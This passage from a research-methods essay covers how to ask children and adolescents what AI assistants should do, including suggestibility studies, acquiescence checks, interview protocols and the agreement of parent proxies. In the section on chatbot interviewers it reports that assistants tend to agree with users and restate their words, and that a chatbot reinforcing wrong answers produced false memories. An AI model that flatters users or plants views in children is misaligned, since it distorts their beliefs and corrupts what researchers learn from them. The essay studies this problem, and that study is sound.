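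She may have had no view before the question suggested one. If she now believes that helpers should tell mothers, and would say the same to her aunt next week, the interview has changed her belief. She may instead think the helper should keep quiet but say yes because she doesn't want to contradict an adult, which psychologists call *compliance*. Or she may say yes to most questions regardless of content, which is called *acquiescence*. In that case she would also have agreed that the helper should keep the quarrel secret.

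Acquiescence, compliance and a changed belief can all produce the same recorded answer, but the remedies differ. Asking the opposite question exposes acquiescence. Compliance should fall if the child can answer in private, or if the interviewer seems to have no opinion. A changed belief is the hardest to remedy because the child now sincerely holds the view she reports, so the interviewer has to avoid suggesting it.

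### The Sam Stone study

Most of the evidence comes from research on child witnesses. Leichtman and Ceci (1995), in *The Effects of Stereotypes and Suggestions on Preschoolers' Reports*, studied 176 children aged 3 to 6 at American day-care centres. A stranger called Sam Stone visited each classroom for about two minutes. He greeted the class, said he liked the story the teacher was reading, walked around the room and left.

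In the month before the visit, some children heard stories in which Sam was kind but clumsy and always breaking things. After the visit, some were interviewed four times with questions that presupposed he had ripped a book and dirtied a teddy bear ("Was Sam Stone happy or sad that he got that bear dirty?"). One group had both the stories and the suggestive interviews, and a control group had neither. Ten weeks after the visit, a new interviewer asked every child what had happened, then asked about the book and the bear. If a child said that Sam had damaged them, the interviewer asked whether the child had seen him do it, and finally challenged the claim: "You didn't really see him do this, did you?"

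The table gives the share of false answers among the 3- and 4-year-olds.

| What the children had heard | Said Sam did it | Said they saw it | Still said so when challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing misleading | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Stories about his clumsiness | 37% | 18% | 10% |
| Suggestive questions | 53% | 35% | 12% |
| Both | 72% | 44% | 21% |

The falling figures across each row help separate belief from compliance. Many children who said that Sam had dirtied the bear were repeating something they had heard, and dropped the claim when asked if they had seen it. Those who kept making the claim probably believed it. But the challenge is also a leading question, so some of the children who dropped the claim may have been complying with the new interviewer. The 21% is therefore only a rough guide to how many had a false memory.

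Children aged 5 and 6 made fewer errors. After suggestive questions alone, 38% of their answers blamed Sam, but only two of the 22 children still claimed to have seen him do it when challenged. The researchers assigned eight whole classrooms to the four conditions, so differences between classrooms may explain part of the gaps.

Among the children who had heard both the stories and the suggestions, 46% of the younger ones and 30% of the older ones accused Sam before the last interviewer mentioned a book or a bear. An open question does not undo an earlier suggestion. In a value study, the suggestion might come from the researcher's explanation when she asks the child to take part, or from a school assembly the week before about telling a trusted adult.

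Researchers can't expect to recognize the affected answers just by listening, either. Leichtman and Ceci showed videos of three of the children to 119 researchers and clinicians who worked on children's testimony. They found the least accurate child the most credible and the four-year-old who got everything right the least credible.

Children sometimes know they are complying. Leichtman and Ceci describe a Texas murder case in which a girl's testimony helped send a man to death row. She later withdrew it, explaining, "I thought they wanted me to be certain, so I said I was certain". A court stopped the execution, and the man eventually went free.

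### Answering questions that make no sense

In 1980 Martin Hughes and Robert Grieve asked young children questions such as "Is milk bigger than water?" Waterman, Blades and Spencer (2001) recount in *Is a jumper angrier than a tree?* that the children tried to answer instead of asking what the questions meant.

Waterman and colleagues (2000), in *Do children try to answer nonsensical questions?*, found that whether children try to answer such questions depends largely on the format. Children aged 5 to 8 tried to answer three-quarters of the nonsensical yes-or-no questions, but only a small proportion of the open-ended ones. Three weeks later, the same children sorted the questions into sensible and silly, and were nearly always right. So a child may answer a question she knows is senseless, perhaps because she assumes that an adult who asks a yes-or-no question wants a yes or no.

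Younger children are more likely to say yes to a yes-no question, whatever the correct answer. Fritzley and Lee (2003), in *Do young children always say yes to yes-no questions?*, asked two- to five-year-olds about familiar and unfamiliar objects. Two-year-olds consistently leaned towards yes, while three-year-olds gave mixed results. Four- and five-year-olds showed no bias when they could understand the question, but leaned towards *no* when it contained an invented word. In an experiment with 20 children at each age, reported in Fritzley's thesis of the same title (2000), two-year-olds said yes 71% of the time when the correct answer about an unfamiliar object was no, and five-year-olds did so 10% of the time.

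Results from other experiments differ on how early the bias towards yes ends. Peterson and Grant (2001) found it in both younger and older preschoolers. The same children showed no bias when choosing between two options, which favours paired comparisons. These may not work for very young children, however. In an analysis reported by UCI News in *If asked the right way, toddlers will choose broccoli over cake* (2019), two-year-olds picked the second of two options 64% of the time. Three- and four-year-olds picked it half the time, as they would with no bias. But in a follow-up experiment with invented names, most preschoolers favoured the second option, and for most of them the tendency was stronger with longer words. Pictured replies should therefore have short captions, and each should come second for half the children.

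Children's tendency to answer no may be the bigger danger for a company. If a survey asks six-year-olds whether an assistant should "notify a guardian", many won't know the words, and some of those children will say no. The company could then wrongly conclude that six-year-olds want privacy.

### Whether the findings apply to values

Almost all these experiments concern facts. Researchers knew whether Sam Stone had torn the book, so they could count the children's errors. When a child says what an assistant should do about a quarrel, they have no such fact to check her answer against. They can show that two wordings produce different answers, but they can't always tell which answer reflects what she thinks.

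Acquiescence and compliance probably carry over well, because they depend on the form of the question and on who is asking. Findings on false memory carry over less directly. Children could be harder to sway about friendship, which they know a lot about, than about a stranger they saw for two minutes. They could also be easier to sway about AI, because a child who has never wondered what a chatbot should keep secret has no view of their own to weigh against the interviewer's hint. I expect children to be easier to sway on most questions about AI assistants, but nobody seems to have tested this.

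An interviewer who changes a witness's memory has made it worse, but one who asks a ten-year-old to think about the friend's side of the quarrel may change her mind for a good reason. To tell reasons from pressure, the researcher can record the child's view before and after the discussion and ask what changed it. An answer like "I forgot her friend told her a secret" gives a reason, while "you said it was important" suggests pressure.

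### Adapting the NICHD protocol

The best-known method for questioning child witnesses is the NICHD protocol, named after the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development, where Michael Lamb and colleagues developed it in the 1990s. The interviewer first explains the ground rules and has the child practise them. They then talk about something neutral, such as a recent birthday, so that the child gets used to giving long answers. When they reach the event, the interviewer starts with "Tell me everything that happened" and follows up using the child's own words. The interviewer asks specific questions (who, where, when) later, and yes/no questions last, only if essential details are still missing.

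A 2007 review by Lamb and colleagues found that investigators who followed the protocol used at least three times as many open prompts as before, and about half as many suggestive or yes/no ones. Interviewers who were trained in good practice but had no script changed their questioning of children much less. A researcher studying values should therefore follow a written script too.

| Rule | With a witness | In a value interview |
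|---|---|---|
| Open prompts first | "Tell me everything that happened." | "Tell me what you think the helper should do." |
| Follow up in the child's words | "You said he shouted. Tell me about that." | "You said her mum would worry. Tell me more about that." |
| Allow "I don't know" | "What's my dog's name?", as practice | "Which is kinder, a glimp or a florp?", as practice |
| Allow corrections | The interviewer gets the child's age wrong | The interviewer misremembers the story and waits |
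| Don't repeat a question | Ask about another part of the event | Change a detail of the story and say so |

Practice is important because simply telling children they can say "I don't know" does little. Fritzley, Lindsay and Lee (2013), in *Young Children's Response Tendencies Toward Yes–No Questions Concerning Actions*, told 120 children aged 2 to 5 three times that they could say it. The children said it in 1.6% of their answers, even though a third of the questions contained a made-up verb. None of the two-year-olds said it, and a third of the five-year-olds did at least once. It also helps if the interviewer doesn't seem to know the answer. Looking back on this research in the magazine *The Psychologist*, Waterman recalled that people were better at admitting they didn't know when they believed the interviewer hadn't seen the event. An adult in a value study can truthfully say, "I don't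 know what children your age think about this."

"I don't know" also means more than one thing when the question is about values. A witness who says "I don't know" lacks a piece of information, but a child asked about the quarrel may have no view yet, think it depends, or prefer not to say. The researcher should offer these as separate answers and publish how many children chose each. If 30% of seven-year-olds have no view about telling parents, the company shouldn't create one by repeating the question until they pick a side.

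Children take a repeated question as a sign that their first answer was wrong. In experiments with witnesses, children as young as four have changed more than a quarter of their answers when an interviewer repeated the questions. But researchers who want to know whether a child's values are stable have to ask at least twice, as they do with the picture survey. They can hold the second interview on another day and tell the child beforehand, "I ask everybody two times, and it's fine to say the same thing or something different."

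Investigators who follow the protocol avoid mentioning any detail that the child hasn't mentioned, but scenario interviews can't follow this rule because they work by adding details. Once the researcher says that the friend had been hitting the girl, a child may guess that telling is now the right answer. To limit this, the researcher can add details that support different answers and vary their order from child to child.

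Open prompts favour talkative children, much as Kohlberg's dilemmas did. Fritzley and colleagues defend yes/no questions for the very young because two- and three-year-olds often can't answer anything else. A researcher who needs answers from four-year-olds would do better with two puppets that disagree, because the child can then answer without contradicting an adult.

### The reversed-question check

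Large surveys can't rely on open prompts, so researchers need a way to estimate how many children say yes regardless of the question. Suppose 80% of one group of children say yes to "Should it tell your parents?" The researcher then asks a similar group the opposite question, "Should it keep this from your parents?", and 60% say yes. The two figures add up to 140%, so they can't both describe what children want.

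Let $a$ be the share of children who say yes to anything, and $t$ the share of the others who favour telling. Then

$$a+(1-a)\,t=0.80$$

$$a+(1-a)(1-t)=0.60$$

Adding the equations removes $t$ and leaves $1+a=1.40$, so $a$ is 40%. Putting that into the first equation gives $0.6\,t=0.4$, so two-thirds of the remaining children favour telling. Out of every 100 children, 40 say yes to anything, 40 want the assistant to tell and 20 want it to keep the quarrel private.

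The headline figure of 80% is therefore much less certain than it seemed. The calculation doesn't show what the 40 acquiescent children want, so the true figure could be anywhere from 40%, if none of them would favour telling on reflection, to 80%, if all of them would. To report that two-thirds of *all* children favour telling, the researcher has to assume that acquiescent children have the same views as the rest, which is doubtful because they may well be younger or less confident.

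The calculation rests on several other assumptions:

- The two groups are alike, which the researcher can arrange by assigning children to them at random.
- The questions are true opposites. These two aren't quite, because a child may want the assistant to ask the girl first, and say no to both. "Keep this from" also sounds sneakier than "not tell".
- Nobody says no to everything. If 10% do, the same results imply that 50% say yes to everything, and that three-quarters of the rest favour telling.
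- The same share of children acquiesces to each question, and everyone else answers both according to one settled view.

A child who thinks parents should hear about bullying but not about a squabble might reasonably say yes to either question, depending on which situation she pictures, and the check would count her as acquiescent. The result is also imprecise in small samples. With 100 children in each group, the margin of error for $a$ is about ±12 percentage points.

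Both questions need positive wording. Behzadnia and Mehrani Rad, in *Young children's activity involvement and responses to yes/no questions*, asked 107 Persian-speaking preschoolers about a colouring activity and found a "compliance tendency" on both positive and negative questions. Children like these may go along with the wording, saying no to "It shouldn't tell, should it?" as readily as they say yes to "It should tell, shouldn't it?" A researcher who reversed the question by adding "not" could therefore miss the compliance.

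Compliance with an adult's opinion can also go undetected. If the children can tell that the interviewer favours telling, more of them will say yes to the first question and fewer to the second. These changes can cancel out, so $a$ stays the same while $t$ is too high. A low $a$ is good evidence against blanket yes-saying, but it doesn't show that the children spoke freely.

### Adolescents and their friends

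Adolescents' answers may be swayed most by other adolescents. In a 2015 study, Lisa Knoll, Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and colleagues asked 563 visitors to London's Science Museum, aged 8 to 59, to rate how risky everyday situations were. Each visitor then saw a rating that supposedly came from adults or from teenagers, and rated the situation again. People of all ages moved towards the rating they had seen, and younger people moved the most. Most age groups moved further towards the adults' ratings, and only those aged 12 to 14 moved further towards the teenagers'.

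Resistance to peer influence grows after that. Laurence Steinberg and Kathryn Monahan reported in 2007 that it rose steadily from ages 14 to 18 and changed little before or after. They relied on self-reports, and people who give in to friends may not notice it or want to admit it.

An interviewer's neutral face solves only part of the problem for a thirteen-year-old. If she answers in a classroom, her friends may hear her say that she wants her mother to know about a quarrel. A show of hands is the worst method, but co-design sessions and online platforms that display other people's votes carry a similar risk. Adolescents should therefore answer privately before any discussion. They may also react against adults instead of deferring to them. A sixteen-year-old who thinks the study is an excuse for more parental control may oppose every kind of report, including ones she would want in an emergency.

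Talking to friends is also a normal way for teenagers to work out what they value, so researchers shouldn't treat its effect on their answers only as bias. They can question each participant alone before and after a group discussion. If opposition to telling parents rises from 60% to 85%, the reasons participants give will help show whether the group raised a good argument or made one answer embarrassing to give.

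### Pressure from robots and trust in chatbots

Children can feel pressure from machines too. In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) used robots to repeat the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiment. Participants had the easy task of saying which of three lines matched a fourth, but in 12 of the 18 rounds three small humanoid robots first gave the same wrong answer aloud. Of 43 children aged 7 to 9 at a school in Plymouth, 21 did the task alone and 22 did it with the robots. According to the university, the children scored 87% alone and 75% with the robots. On the rounds where the robots were wrong, 74% of the children's errors matched the robots' answer. On the rounds where the robots were right, the children did no worse than those working alone, so the robots' novelty doesn't explain the result.

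Adults in the same experiment went along with three human stooges but not with the robots. The researchers didn't test children with human stooges, so they can't say whether children give in to robots more or less than to people. They also point out that the children may have been deferring to the adult who had introduced the robots. Since the children answered aloud, the experiment shows what they were willing to say, which may not be what they saw.

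A chatbot on a phone has no body and isn't part of a group, so trust may matter more than group pressure. In 2025, the British charity Internet Matters reported in *Me, Myself & AI* that 40% of the 9-to-17-year-olds who used chatbots had no concerns about following their advice, and another 36% weren't sure whether they should be concerned. In Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, from the same year, half of American teens said they didn't trust information or advice from AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner. Trust was somewhat higher at ages 13 and 14 (27%) than at 15 to 17 (20%). The surveys asked about different products and worded their questions differently, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

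Stated trust is also a poor measure of influence, because someone who distrusts chatbots in general may still pick up a view from one. *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026), by the online safety organisation Children of the Digital Age, describes two experiments that measured behaviour instead. Researchers had 14,779 British adults talk to an AI for about seven minutes on average, then recorded whether they signed real petitions or how they divided charitable donations. The study's title, *AI Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, gives its conclusion. Unlike an interviewer, these AIs were trying to persuade, and no comparable experiment on children appears to exist. But a value interview could easily last longer than seven minutes, and many children will have thought less about its subject than adults have about politics.

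### Whether a chatbot should do the interviewing

Anthropic has already used an AI interviewer with its own users. The method is appealing for research with children because picture-story interviews take up so much of an adult's time. A chatbot could conduct them in many languages at once, and it wouldn't frown at an answer or rush the child. Some teenagers might tell it things they would be embarrassed to tell an adult.

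A little evidence suggests that children give better answers to a less imposing questioner. In *Three- and 4-year-old children's response tendencies to various interviewers*, Okanda, Kanda and colleagues (2013) asked 115 Japanese children simple questions about objects such as a cup and a shoehorn. Four-year-olds tended to say yes when a woman they didn't know questioned them in person. When a woman or a robot asked the same kind of questions on video, they didn't tend to say yes, but they did tend to say no about unfamiliar objects. Three-year-olds tended to say yes to almost every questioner. The benefit seems to come from the video and not from the robot, so an adult on video might work as well as a robot.

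The case against is stronger for an AI that makes up its own questions. In a 2024 experiment by Samantha Chan, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 200 people watched a video of a robbery and then answered questions, some of them misleading. A chatbot that confirmed and elaborated on people's wrong answers produced over three times as many false memories as no questioning, and 1.7 times as many as a written survey with the same misleading questions. The researchers had designed the chatbot to do this, but ordinary assistants also tend to agree with users and to restate what they say in tidier words. If a child says "her mum might be cross", an assistant may reply "So you feel that privacy really matters here", and the child may adopt that as their own answer.

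When an assistant asks people how assistants should behave, it is also asking them to judge it. Vollmer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated a computer more kindly when it asked for the rating itself than when another computer asked. In a later Japanese project, summarised in KAKEN, a database of publicly funded research, robots and humans asked children about their own good and bad traits. The children answered both similarly, and the older ones tended to consider the questioner's feelings. If a company's own chatbot asks a nine-year-old whether it should keep her secrets, she may try not to hurt its feelings. The company may also prefer that she say yes, since users who expect the chatbot to report to their parents might leave.

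The most serious objection to using a chatbot is that it may be less safe for the child. A person in the room can see that she has started to cry, and can act if she reveals that someone is hurting her. A chatbot may miss the crying and the disclosure, and it can't keep the promise about whom the researcher will tell unless a trained adult is reading along.

A person should interview children under about ten, and may use an app only to read out fixed questions and captions. From ten to twelve, a chatbot could ask scripted questions with an adult in the room. Adolescents could reasonably choose between a person and a chatbot for most topics, if the chatbot can only pick follow-ups from an approved list and a trained adult is on call. The chatbot should have a plain name and no face, and shouldn't carry the brand of the product under discussion.

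Researchers could test this advice by randomly assigning adolescents to a human or a scripted chatbot and asking both groups about the quarrel. With 300 in each group, they could detect a gap of roughly eight percentage points. A gap wouldn't show which answers were more honest. If teenagers were more willing to tell the chatbot that parents should stay out of it, they might be speaking more freely, or they might be telling it what they thought it wanted to hear. Running the reversed-question check in both groups would at least show whether one interviewer got more automatic yeses.

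## Asking parents to answer for their children

Some children can't answer even a well-worded question. A three-year-old may not follow an interview in which two puppets disagree, and a child with a severe speech disability may need more help than an interviewer can give. Researchers then usually ask a parent, who knows the child well and can fill in a form in ten minutes. But a parent can understand the same question in several ways, which changes what the answer means.

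### Three questions for a parent

Suppose a researcher asks a father whether an assistant should tell him when his daughter has fallen out with a friend. He may think she would say no, and that it would be best for her to tell him herself when she is ready. But he may still want a message because he worries. If the father has only one box to fill in, the researcher can't tell which of these opinions he is giving.

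Pickard and Knight drew a similar distinction in 2005 for proxies, people who rate a patient's quality of life on the patient's behalf. A proxy can answer as he thinks the patient would (the *proxy-patient* perspective) or give his own view of the patient (the *proxy-proxy* perspective). They called the difference between the patient's answer and the proxy's attempt to reproduce it the *inter-rater gap*, and the difference between the proxy's two answers the *intra-proxy gap*.

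Asking a parent what is best for a child extends the second perspective from how the child is doing to what should happen to her. Neither perspective covers what the proxy wants for himself. This matters less in medicine, where a wife who rates her husband's pain usually gains nothing from the score. It matters more when a father says that an AI assistant should report to him, because he is the one who will get the reports.

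| Question | What the answer is evidence of | A likely source of error |
|---|---|---|
| "What would your daughter say?" | The child's own view | The parent doesn't know, or assumes that she agrees with him |
| "What would be best for her?" | The child's interests | The parent sees only part of her life |
| "What do you want, as her parent?" | The parent's wishes | The parent is embarrassed to admit them |

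In dementia research, proxies' answers depend on whether they are asked for the patient's view or their own. *Self-reported quality of life in progressive cognitive decline* cites a meta-analysis in which proxies' ratings differed from patients' own by 0.25 standard deviations when proxies answered as they thought the patient would, and by 0.53 when they gave their own view. Egan (2019), in *DO INTRA-PROXY GAPS EMERGE WHEN FAMILY CAREGIVERS ASSESS QOL FROM DIFFERENT PERSPECTIVES?*, had 36 family caregivers rate the same relative from both perspectives, and their answers changed in 11 of 13 areas of life. Unlike a five-year-old, these relatives had had decades to tell their families what they cared about. Nobody seems to have measured the same gaps for children's values.

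### How well parents and children agree

Most of the evidence on parents as informants concerns children's emotional and behavioural problems. In 1987 Thomas Achenbach and colleagues combined 119 studies in which different people had rated the same child. Two people in the same role, such as a mother and a father, agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.60. The average was 0.28 for people in different roles, such as a parent and a teacher, and 0.22 between children's ratings of themselves and other people's ratings of them. *Psychometric properties of the Brief Problem Monitor (BPM)* reports that Achenbach found a correlation of 0.25 between parents and children.

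Agreement was no better in later research. *The validity of the multi-informant approach* (De Los Reyes, Augenstein and colleagues, 2015) combined 341 studies published between 1989 and 2014 and found an average correlation of 0.28 across all kinds of informants.

A correlation of 0.25 is weak. If the scores follow the usual bell curve, then of the half of children who say they are unhappiest, parents' ratings will put about 58% in the unhappier half, compared with 50% by chance.

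Informants agree slightly more about problems they can see. De Los Reyes and colleagues found a correlation of 0.30 for *externalizing* problems, such as fighting, and 0.25 for *internalizing* ones, such as anxiety. A girl's distress about her friend is mostly internal, and so is her opinion about who should be told about it. The difference is small, though, so visibility can't be the main reason for disagreement.

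Parents of young children are no better at rating their children's general well-being. In *Factors influencing agreement between child self-report and parent proxy-reports*, which covers 103 children aged five and a half to eight and a half, agreement on overall quality of life was 0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and 0.23 for the oldest group. These parents thought their children were doing better than the children did. *Health-Related Quality of Life in Children*, a 2026 review of research on childhood cancer, describes the opposite bias, with parents reporting more problems than their children do. Researchers therefore can't apply a standard correction to parents' answers.

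Some of the disagreement comes from the measurements themselves. If $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation between what the child values and what the parent believes she values, a survey will find

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_c\,R_p}$$

where $R_c$ and $R_p$ are the reliabilities of the child's and the parent's answers. Children's rankings in the picture-survey app had a reliability of about 0.31. Suppose that parents' answers had a reliability of 0.80. Then even parents who knew their children's values perfectly would score only about 0.50, and an observed correlation of 0.25 would correspond to a true one of about 0.50. So a low correlation doesn't prove that parents know their children badly.

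### When both of them are right

Two informants can also disagree because they see the child in different places. A girl may be miserable at school, where her former friend sits two desks away, and cheerful at home with her little brother. Her teacher says she is unhappy, her father says she is fine, and both are describing what they see. If a researcher treats the difference as error and averages the two reports, the result describes her as mildly sad, which fits her neither at school nor at home.

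Psychologists call this *situational specificity*. When it explains a disagreement, the two reports together show where the trouble is. But some parents are wrong, so a researcher shouldn't assume it explains every disagreement. She can check by asking both informants about the same place: "When she's at school, would she want a grown-up to know?" If they still disagree, different settings are not the reason. Even in mental health, where clinicians have compared such reports for decades, there are no agreed guidelines for combining them, according to *Integrating multi-informant reports of youth mental health*.

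Values should by definition vary less across settings than moods do. Still, a girl may value loyalty most when she is with her friends and obedience most at home, so her father mostly sees the obedience.

Disagreement can also be a sign of trouble in the family. *Attachment Problems and Mentalizing Capacity Relate to Parent–Child Informant Discrepancies* cites several studies in which larger differences between parents' and children's reports were associated with more family conflict. If the same is true of values, parents will be the least reliable proxies in the families where it matters most whether an assistant reports to them.

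### Shared values and projected ones

Parents and children don't, on the whole, value the same things, so parents can't reliably predict a child's values from their own. *Accounting for Parent–Child Value Congruence* (2008) describes parents' success in passing on their values as quite limited. Agreement is usually high for religious values and lower for most others. In *Personal values and involvement in problem behaviors among Bahamian early adolescents*, a survey of 309 boys and 338 girls, the few significant correlations all linked a parent's value to a different value in the child, such as parents' conservation to girls' self-enhancement, and the strongest was only −0.14.

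Parents tend to overestimate how similar their children's values are to their own. Stattin and Kim (2018), in *Both parents and adolescents project their own values*, studied 518 pairs of parents and adolescents in Sweden. Each person rated how important humanistic, environmental and achievement values were to them and to the other. Both generations assumed that the other's values were much like their own, and neither was very accurate. A father who says his daughter would want him to know something may therefore be reporting his own wish without noticing.

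The Israeli psychologist Ariel Knafo and Shalom Schwartz, whose theory the picture survey uses, studied the reverse question of how accurately adolescents perceive their parents' values. In *Parenting and Adolescents' Accuracy in Perceiving Parental Values* (Knafo and Schwartz, 2003), 547 Israelis aged 16 to 18 reported what values they thought their parents wanted them to hold. They were more accurate if they found their parents warm and responsive, and less accurate if the parents were autocratic or indifferent. *Identity formation and parent-child value congruence in adolescence* (Knafo and Schwartz, 2004), a later study of 267 adolescents, found that those who were actively exploring who they wanted to be saw their parents' values more clearly. It seems likely that warm parents are also good at reading their children, but neither result shows this. A researcher could test it by asking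 children how easy their parents are to talk to, then checking whether the parents rated easier to talk to are better at predicting their children's answers.

Similarity between parents' and children's values can mislead researchers because, as Barni, Knafo and colleagues (2014) point out in *Parent-Child Value Similarity Across and Within Cultures*, unrelated people in the same culture also share values. A mother in Madrid will correctly predict that her son puts kindness above power, but so would a stranger from the same city. To find out how much knowing the child improves parents' predictions, researchers have to compare them with predictions by people who don't know the child.

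### Agreement by chance

The same problem affects any survey that reports how often parents' and children's answers match. Suppose researchers ask 100 children whether an assistant should help them tell a parent about a quarrel (option A) or simply listen (option B), and 70 choose A. The researchers then ask one parent of each child to predict the child's answer, and 80 predict A. The answers match in 62 families, which sounds like moderate success.

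| | Parent predicts A | Parent predicts B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child prefers A | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Child prefers B | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

In fact these parents know nothing about their own children's preferences. They predict A for 80% of the children who prefer A (56 of 70) and for 80% of those who prefer B (24 of 30). If the researchers shuffled the parents' forms and handed them out at random, they would expect the same rate of agreement:

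$$p_e=0.70\times0.80+0.30\times0.20=0.62$$

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the agreement that researchers observe and $p_e$ the agreement they would expect by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 if parents are always right and 0 if they do no better than chance. Here it is (0.62 − 0.62) / 0.38 = 0. If the same parents and children had matched in 74 families, kappa would be 0.12 / 0.38, or about 0.32, so the parents would be doing only modestly better than chance. Verstraete, Lloyd and colleagues (2020) used kappa in *How does the EQ-5D-Y Proxy version 1 perform*, which tested a health questionnaire that adults fill in for children aged 3 to 6.

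A company that assumed every child wants A, without asking parents, would be right 70% of the time, compared with 62% for the parents. But its kappa would be 0, because it couldn't identify any child who wants B. Kappa can also be low when parents make few mistakes, if nearly all children want the same thing. If 95% of children want A, parents predict A for 95%, and the two match in 92% of families, kappa is only 0.16. Researchers should publish the whole table of parents' predictions and children's answers so that readers can see which children the parents got wrong.

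Parents who can't predict their own child's answer may still, as a group, come close to the overall share of children who choose each option. In the example, they predicted 80% for option A when the true figure was 70%. That might be accurate enough to set a default for all children of that age, but not to choose a setting for an individual child.

If parents do know something, researchers can use families in which both answered to correct the total in families where only the parent can. Let $s$ be the share of children preferring A whose parents predict A, and $f$ the share of children preferring B whose parents also predict A. If parents in the second set of families predict A for a share $q$, the estimated share of children who prefer A is

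$$\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

Suppose that parent and child both say A in 62 of the 74 matching families and both say B in the other 12. Then $s$ is 62/70, or 0.89, and $f$ is 18/30, or 0.60. If parents of younger children predict A for 75% of them, the corrected estimate is about 53%. With 200 younger children, the margin of error for $q$ is about six percentage points, and the correction increases it to 21 points, even if $s$ and $f$ are exact. The correction also assumes that parents of five-year-olds are as accurate as parents of eight-year-olds. In the first table, where kappa is 0, the parents' answers contain no information about their children's, so $s$ and $f$ are equal and the formula divides by zero.

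### The precedent in child health

Health economists have argued for years about whether adults should answer for children, because the answers affect which treatments a health service pays for. The EQ-5D-Y-3L questionnaire covers five areas of a child's health: walking about, looking after herself, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and feeling worried, sad or unhappy. Each area has three levels, giving 243 possible health states. Children aged 8 to 15 fill it in themselves, and a proxy does so for those aged 4 to 7, according to the user guide cited in *Psychometric evaluation of the EQ-5D-Y-3L in Ethiopian pediatric inpatients*.

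A health service also needs to know how bad each state is. Under the questionnaire's official protocol, adults from the general public judge this for an imaginary 10-year-old. In one task, the adult compares ten years in poor health with a shorter life in full health. If seven healthy years seem as good as ten years with a lot of pain, the painful state gets a value of 0.7. In another, the adult picks which of two states is better for the child.

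In *Comparison of Adult and Adolescent Preferences Toward EQ-5D-Y-3L Health States*, Prevolnik Rupel, Ramos-Goñi and colleagues (2021) gave the second task to at least 1,000 adults and 700 adolescents aged 11 to 17 in each of three countries, Germany, Slovenia and Spain. The adolescents answered for themselves, and 89% of them gave answers of acceptable quality, compared with 79% of the adults.

Adolescents and adults both ranked self-care last in all three countries. In Slovenia and Spain, both groups ranked pain as most important, but adolescents gave it less weight than adults did and gave more to walking and self-care. (The paper's abstract lists anxiety and depression instead of pain, which doesn't match its detailed results.) In Germany, the two groups' priorities did not differ significantly. Studies elsewhere have found other patterns, including an Australian study, cited by Prevolnik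 Rupel and colleagues, in which adults gave more weight to pain than adolescents did and less to anxiety or depression.

The comparison changes both who answers and whom they think about, because the adults thought about a 10-year-old while the adolescents thought about themselves. A sixteen-year-old who minds losing her independence might mind it less for a 10-year-old. So the study shows that the official method gives different results from adolescents' own answers, but not that adults misjudge what adolescents want.

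It is also unclear whose wishes the adults' answers reflect. Åström, Conte and colleagues (2022), in *‘Like holding the axe on who should live or not’*, interviewed ten Swedish adults and ten adolescents, mostly 16 or 17, while they did both tasks for a 10-year-old. Some thought about what the child would want and others about what a parent would want. One adult said she would want her own children to live as long as possible, which she called selfish, but thought the child might see no point in living only to suffer. All of them finished the tasks, though many asked what right they had to decide and some would rather have asked the child.

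Most participants found it horrible to shorten a child's life, even when the child was imaginary. This reluctance can distort the results. Åström and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the same state of health got a higher value for a child than for an adult. If a state is worth 0.8 for a child and 0.7 for an adult, a cure adds 0.2 healthy years for each year a child lives and 0.3 for an adult. Adults who can't bear to shorten a child's life may therefore make treating the child look less worthwhile.

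Some arguments favor using adults' values because adults vote and pay for health care, and because children have little experience of medical decisions. An argument for using adolescents' values instead is that adolescents have to live with the illness. An October 2025 paper on Hungary's valuation study, *Child- versus adult-perspective composite time trade-off valuations for the EQ-5D-Y-3L*, repeats two objections to the protocol: adults may not be able to represent a child's experience, and children have a right to express their own views.

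The case for asking adults is weaker for AI assistants. Taxpayers don't fund most of them, and paying for his daughter's subscription doesn't make a parent an authority on her friendships. The argument from inexperience is also weaker, because adolescents have had more practice with quarrels than with surgery. It is stronger on questions of safety, where a twelve-year-old may never have encountered the harm.

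### What parents and minors want from AI

Recent surveys show that parents often misjudge how their children use AI. The Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 American and Australian families and found that 38% of children said they had used generative AI in the past week, but only 27% of parents said their child had. Pew's American survey found a similar gap, but McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) report in *What parents say about their teen’s AI use* that about three in ten parents weren't sure whether their teen used AI and only 18% said no. Many of these parents were aware that they didn't know, so a proxy survey without a "not sure" option will turn their doubt into false predictions.

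European parents made a different mistake, overestimating how many young people use AI for personal advice and companionship. Della Volpe, Arthur and colleagues (2026), in *What Kids and Families Think About AI Across the EU*, surveyed families in Denmark, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain. A third of parents thought young people used AI for personal advice, compared with 18% of teens who said they did. For companionship, the figures were 20% and 5%. The parents seem to have been describing young people in general, so the figures don't show that they misjudged their own children. They may have been thinking of news stories about lonely teenagers and chatbots.

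On questions about what people want, parents and teens differ most over schoolwork. In the European survey, 49% of teens said using AI for assignments was innovative and should be encouraged, while 49% of parents said it was unethical and deserved consequences. Common Sense Media (2026) found a similar split between American parents and minors aged 12 to 17. A company that relied on parents' answers would misjudge what students want, though students have an obvious interest in the outcome.

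Parents and minors agree more about safeguards. Three-quarters of each group in the American survey supported government oversight of AI. In Europe, 73% of teens supported safety tests before companies release AI tools to people their age, and 68% supported age checks that would limit their own access. How closely parents and teens agree also depends on the country. The share of teens worried about various harms from AI was close to the share of parents in Poland and Spain, but 23 points lower in Denmark and 29 points lower in the Netherlands. Parents' answers may therefore be a better guide to teenagers' worries in Poland than in the Netherlands.

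Similar percentages don't show that parents agree with their own children. In the American survey, 84% of parents and 76% of minors worried about AI misusing children's data. If each minor had a parent in the survey, parent and child could agree in as few as 60% of families or as many as 92%. If their answers were unrelated, they would agree in about 68%.

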